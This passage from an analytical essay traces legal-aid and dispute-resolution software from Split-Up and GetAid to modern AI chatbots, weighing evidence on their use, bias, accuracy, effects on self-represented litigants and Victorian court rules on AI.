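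Only 35 people completed the survey at the end, about one for every 570 uses. Of these, 63 per cent said JusticeBot had given them the information they needed to understand their situation, and 89 per cent would recommend it. The survey did not record whether they later settled, went to the tribunal or kept their home.

Amica, a service for separating couples in Australia, is much closer to Split-Up. The design company Portable developed it with the Legal Services Commission of South Australia, the state's legal aid body, and Zeleznikow was a consultant. According to Schmitz and Zeleznikow, amica combines rules with machine learning, as Split-Up did, and suggests how a couple might divide their property. The Commission backed a public tool of the kind that Victoria Legal Aid never opened to its clients.

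Amica shows that Split-Up's approach can be used outside a university, but not that couples do better with it. Counting the couples who accept the suggested division would not settle the question. Some may have got a fair result quickly and cheaply, while in others one person may have given up too much because the figure looked official. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the agreements with what courts award on similar facts.

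### Explanations for low use

In 2019, Zeleznikow concluded that a failure to address "user centric" issues, more than inadequate software, had held back technology in law. Besides ease of use, he counts ethics, fairness, governance, security and trust among these issues, so even a lack of regulation qualifies as a failure to address users' needs. This explanation is hard to test because it is broad enough to fit almost any failure.

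He and Schmitz make the narrower claim that people will not use online dispute resolution unless it is designed around its users. Some independent evidence supports this. Researchers at the University of Arizona studied how easily people could use Utah's online dispute platform, and recommended simpler registration and document sharing, better help, and clearer explanations of users' legal options. JusticeBot's many "Other" answers suggest a similar problem. This evidence shows that people can struggle with a service once they have found it, but it does not explain why services close or never open.

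Victoria Legal Aid kept GetAid in house, so applicants never had a chance to reject it. It may have done so because the questions were too hard for the public, which would support Zeleznikow's diagnosis, but he does not say that this was the reason. Rechtwijzer is stronger evidence against the diagnosis. Its developers worked with user experience specialists, wrote in plain language and designed the process around the couple, but it still closed. Zeleznikow attributes its failure to commercial reasons unrelated to its quality.

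Money is a better explanation for Rechtwijzer. HiiL itself says that mediation services attract few users and so have little to invest, yet good online procedures are expensive to build. They are also expensive to maintain. A research grant may pay for the first version, but lawyers must then check the content every time the law changes. JusticeBot's developers tried to reduce this cost with an editing tool that lets legal experts change the content without a programmer. The cost of upkeep probably explains why tools disappear after some years better than why few people use them at first.

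Schmitz and Zeleznikow report that Maurits Barendrecht, who developed Rechtwijzer, blames the public bodies responsible for courts and legal aid, which he says had no process for adopting an innovation and expanding it. This explanation is convenient for a developer because it doesn't fault the design, but it fits more of the cases than the others do. GetAid depended on a legal aid body that never opened it to clients. JusticeBot got most of its users from a tribunal's website, and British Columbia's tribunal was supported by legislation and a public budget. In 2017, Zeleznikow gave a partly institutional explanation for the new interest in such tools, attributing it to lawyers' growing concern with efficiency and their acceptance of the web as a safe place to do business.

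Zeleznikow (2022) later went further, arguing in *Online Dispute Resolution* that the Canadian tribunal succeeded mainly because the provincial government made it the only forum for the disputes it covers. This is hard to reconcile with his view that neglect of users was the main obstacle, since people with no alternative will use even a badly designed service. It also means that the Solution Explorer's 35,146 uses were not all voluntary, because the tool is the first step in making a claim.

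When a tribunal is compulsory, it is also more important to know who stayed away. Zeleznikow warns that an online-only forum could cause major problems for people who have trouble using the internet. The tribunal also offers its services by phone, by post and at 65 government offices, and it reports that over 99 per cent of participants chose to use it online. But that figure excludes anyone who was put off and never made a claim.

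To find those people, researchers have to survey the whole population about its legal problems. Westermann and Benyekhlef cite a 2021 Canadian survey in which people had resolved only 21 per cent of their problems from the previous three years. If web tools are improving access to justice, that percentage should rise faster in places that offer them than in similar places that do not.

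## The risks Zeleznikow named, compared with evidence on AI chatbots

The abstract of Zeleznikow's 2002 article presents web tools as support for litigants and does not mention dangers. MIT Technology Review's *Logging On to Your Lawyer* (2005) describes opponents who had long thought it dangerous and unethical for a machine to make legal decisions. Zeleznikow and Stranieri hoped that their company, JustSys, could build online systems that did not make such decisions.

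In his 2017 article on robojustice for The Conversation, Zeleznikow also discussed critics' more specific fears that machine learning would worsen bias against minorities and widen the gap between people who can and cannot afford good lawyers. In 2021, Schmitz and Zeleznikow added inaccurate advice, advice that nobody can explain, loss of privacy, the rules against practising law without a licence, and danger to victims of domestic violence. All of these texts came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they concern programs like Split-Up.

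### How chatbots differ from GetAid and Split-Up

AI chatbots use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Split-Up covered one area of law, which its developers had modelled with experts' help. A litigant can ask a chatbot about any area of law, even if no one has built a model of it. About half of JusticeBot's users could not find their problem on its list, whereas chatbot users don't have to choose from a list. But a chatbot does not have to base its answers on rules that experts have checked, and it can give different answers to the same question.

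Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, used language models for a task similar to GetAid's, deciding whether tenants in Missouri qualified for free legal help. They coded the formal requirements as rules and gave the model each legal aid program's other criteria as plain text. The model read a tenant's description of the problem, then accepted the case, refused it or asked another question.

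The researchers tested eight models on 16 tenants' problems under three programs' criteria. The best model gave the expected answer in 39 of 48 cases, and two of the nine disagreements were the researchers' own mistakes. Across all 384 answers, the models wrongly accepted a tenant 49 times and wrongly refused one only three times. A wrong refusal is the more harmful error because it may make an eligible person give up, while a wrong acceptance leads only to an unnecessary phone call. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The method is also easier to maintain, because staff can edit a paragraph when the criteria change instead of redrawing a decision tree.

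A decision tree prompts users for the facts it needs, while a chatbot starts from whatever they thought worth mentioning. *LexPilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then wrote a request for advice from memory. The students without legal training wrote nearly as much as the law students but included only 68.1 per cent of the key details, compared with 86.6 per cent for the law students. People know their own disputes better than a stranger's, so the gap may be smaller in real life. A good chatbot can also ask for missing facts, although the expert who reviewed 11 conversations for Steenhuis and Westermann found that the model had failed to ask useful questions in most of them.

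### Bias that is already in the law

Zeleznikow accepted in 2017 that algorithms would continue existing biases. He said they do so because they largely copy and amplify trends in the legal system, and that "real justice" requires a change in the law.

Zeleznikow's reply works for a program that copies judges' bias but not for one that amplifies it. Suppose a couple has A$500,000 to divide and a trial would cost the wife A$40,000. Suppose also that a fair judge would give her 60 per cent, but that judges are biased and give women in her position 55 per cent. If a program copies the bias and forecasts 55 per cent, she learns that she would have A$235,000 after a trial and that any better offer is worth taking. The bias costs her A$25,000, but it would have cost her the same in court. If the program amplifies the bias and forecasts 50 per cent, she may accept as little as A$210,000, which is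 A$25,000 less than she would have had after a trial.

Even the accurate forecast can keep her share low. Once her husband has seen it, he has no reason to offer 60 per cent, and if they settle, no judge can correct the practice. The forecast helps her prepare only if it comes with reasons, because with the percentage alone she would know what to accept without knowing what to argue. Split-Up let users see the argument behind a percentage, so a wife could find that a low rating for homemaking had reduced her share and collect evidence about it.

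Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested four chatbot models for gender bias by asking them to divide the parenting time in a realistic Czech divorce case that the researchers wrote. In each version, one parent had done something harmful or had a problem such as depression or debt. Half the versions named the parents Adam and Eve, and half called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers. The table gives the average share of time the models awarded to the parent with the harmful conduct or problem.

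| Conduct | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heavy drinking | 30% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Violence towards the children | 3% | 19% | 2% | 7% |
| Violence towards the other parent | 22% | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| Moving the children away without consent | 43% | 63% | 46% | 59% |

The models gave the violent mother much more time than the violent father when the parents were named, but treated the two alike when they had neutral labels. But most of the gap for moving the children away remains under the neutral labels, probably because Parent 2 had taken the parental leave.

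These results are preliminary. Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests, and three of their four models were small, cheap ones from 2025. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for much of the difference. On average, it gave 68 per cent of parenting time to a mother who had attacked the father, and 27 per cent to a father who had attacked the mother. The first figure is so strange that it may partly reflect answers in which the model reported the wrong parent's share. This is hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the raw answers.

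Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6 per cent of cases in 2012 and 64.5 per cent in 2024. A model trained mainly on older material would favour mothers more than today's judges do, and a father who relied on it might give up time with his children that a court would have granted him. Zeleznikow's group could revise Split-Up when judges changed their approach to domestic abuse, but a litigant cannot tell which years a chatbot's answer reflects.

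In 2021 Schmitz and Zeleznikow gave a more practical reply, drawing on a proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to manage bias before design, during development and after release. A legal aid body can insist on this when it commissions a tool, but a litigant using a general-purpose chatbot has to take the product as it is.

### Whether chatbots narrow the gap

Zeleznikow answered the fear of a wider gap by arguing that class already divides access to law. He wrote that people who can pay for good lawyers will always have an advantage, but that software can partly offset it by giving others advice they could not get before. If he is right, more people should be able to pursue a claim alone and benefit from doing so.

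More people in the United States are going to court without a lawyer. Most of the evidence comes from federal courts, which do not handle divorces. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million cases that did not involve prisoners. The self-represented share rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves was almost flat before ChatGPT, then grew by about three percentage points a year. Average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 55 per cent, from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 3 per cent.

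AI may not be the main cause of the rise in self-represented filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove it is. Tashea, a critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests that consumer debt may be driving people into court. He notes that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, before AI tools were widely available.

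Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts as a comparison. Prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots, so the comparison should remove causes that affect both groups. By 2025 self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. But consumer debt also affects people outside prison more, so the comparison does not rule out Tashea's explanation. The size of the recent increase is stronger evidence against it.

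Cohen-Sasson also checked the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for signs of AI: even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, the net share with strong signs was 13.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release. The additional filings make up a larger share, about 35 per cent, of self-represented plaintiffs' filings in the later period. Either the measure misses a lot of AI use, or other causes brought many of these people to court.

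Zhang and colleagues set out a simple model of who would be affected if AI made drafting easier. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop it, and chooses whichever has the highest expected value. Suppose a lawyer costs $9,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while a person alone wins 30 per cent of the time and spends effort worth $3,000. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000. If a chatbot halves the effort, the range widens to $5,000 to $25,000.

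People with claims worth $5,000 to $10,000 gain access to justice that they did not have. People with claims worth $20,000 to $25,000 give up a lawyer and half their chance of winning. They benefit only if they have judged that chance correctly, so a chatbot that made them overconfident would leave them worse off.

In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 per cent of the complaints with strong signs of AI came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, against 70.2 per cent of the others, so a few habitual litigants do not account for all of the growth. But the newcomers do not seem to be mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Given the quarterly counts, filings with a waiver grew by about 30 per cent and filings without one by about 70 per cent. Lawyers at the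 top of the market have not become cheaper either. According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 per cent in 2025 while billing almost the same number of hours.

Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints with strong signs of AI and 53.6 per cent of the others, and Cohen-Sasson found no advantage in win rates. These results do not show that AI harmed anyone's case. If drafting is easier, people will also file weaker claims that they would once have dropped, and the dismissal rate will rise even if every complaint is better written.

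eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports Shah and Levy's figures for self-represented cases in general. Courts dismissed about 60 per cent of cases before AI and 63 per cent after, and wins stayed below 1 per cent. Settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent. If those rates hold while filings are up by more than half, there will be about three-quarters more settlements. That could be a substantial benefit, depending on what the plaintiffs received.

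### Convincing advice that may be wrong

The complaints with strong signs of AI also cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. Cohen-Sasson counted the citations but did not check whether the cases existed or supported the argument. Courts have received citations that fail such a check, and the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) warns that people have suffered from relying on made-up cases and legislation.

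In Toulmin's terms, an invented case is a warrant with false backing. Split-Up also produced its reasons after its forecast, but experts had supplied the statute sections and cases that supported them. A chatbot can give a fluent explanation for any answer, so a litigant may find its explanation more convincing than Split-Up's while having less reason to trust it.

A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the long legal assignments. The assignments resemble work in a law firm, and one mistake can fail a whole assignment, so the result probably overstates the risk for a tenant with a simple question about a deposit. The result is more relevant to a litigant who expects a chatbot to handle the whole case.

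### Privacy, licences and domestic violence

A useful answer about a divorce depends on details of income, health, children and sometimes violence. The Supreme Court of Victoria warns that anything entered into a public AI tool could become public, and tells litigants to keep confidential or sensitive information out of it. A self-represented litigant who follows that advice will get a worse answer. A law firm can pay for a closed tool, which keeps the information in a controlled environment, so the privacy problem also widens the gap between people with and without lawyers.

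Schmitz and Zeleznikow report a concern that software offering advice directly to the public may amount to practising law without a licence, but they also complain that licensing rules keep people from cheaper helpers without law degrees. In Idaho, the rules were a reason to build software. Court staff could not advise people seeking protection orders and found it distressing to turn them away, so the court's technology committee wanted Branting's program on computers in courthouse lobbies. Licensing also gives clients some protection. In Victoria, a lawyer who files unchecked AI output may face the professional regulator and a personal order to pay costs. A litigant who files unchecked advice from a chatbot may also have to pay costs, but the court's rules put no duty on the company that supplied the chatbot.

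On domestic violence, Schmitz and Zeleznikow worried that online services would treat an urgent case like any other dispute. They found no service that identified such cases, and proposed "tripwires" that would send help when a user's answers or location data suggested danger. But they also described abusers who use spyware to follow a victim's phone, and a service that collects locations could create another record for an abuser to find. Asking about violence is safer, and a program built for separating couples can ask every user, preferably when the other partner is not present. If a frightened user asks a chatbot only about the house, the violence may never come up, and the chatbot may help her negotiate with someone she should not be dealing with directly.

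### Limits on automation and the rules in Victoria

In 2017 Zeleznikow wrote that algorithms should support lawyers without replacing them, that AI should not decide the facts of a case, and that unusual cases would always need judges with advanced expertise. His reason was that AI learns from earlier cases. Past judgments can show how much weight judges give to a parent's care of the children, but not which parent in a new case is telling the truth.

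The Supreme Court of Victoria, the state's highest court, takes a similar view. Under guidelines it issued in May 2026, judges must not use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) to decide cases. They may use it to organise documents, write summaries and help with research, but not as a substitute for hearing evidence and finding facts.

These limits protect people whose cases reach a judge, but few cases do. Schmitz and Zeleznikow cite a 2011 estimate that American courts probably decide less than 2 per cent of civil disputes, with the rest ending in settlement or dismissal. A person with an unusual case may settle because of a chatbot's answer, before a judge can notice what is unusual about it.

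For litigants, the Supreme Court of Victoria replaced its 2024 guidelines with a practice note that took effect on 14 May 2026. They may use AI to prepare court documents, and the court accepts that it can improve access to justice. The main conditions are:

- Litigants are responsible for everything they file, and inaccuracies can lead to an order to pay costs.
- They must check that every case and statute exists and supports the point, using a reliable source such as the free database AustLII. Asking another AI tool does not count.
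- Affidavits and witness statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words.
- If the court asks, they must identify the passages AI produced and explain how they checked them.

A careful person can check on AustLII whether a case exists, but judging whether the case supports an argument is much harder, and a litigant who could do that reliably would have less need of a chatbot.

The County Court of Victoria followed with very similar rules, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026). VCAT, the state's civil and administrative tribunal, has its own practice note, *Use of generative artificial intelligence*, which covers acceptable uses and when people should disclose them. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's national list, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), current at 9 June 2026, has no entry for the Magistrates'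 Court of Victoria, where many of GetAid's intended applicants would have appeared.

Divorcing couples come under a federal court's rules instead. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a direction on 29 May that requires similar checks and bars anyone from using AI in ways that compromise the safety of children or other court users. If someone misuses AI, the court can disregard the material, order costs or refer the matter to a regulator.
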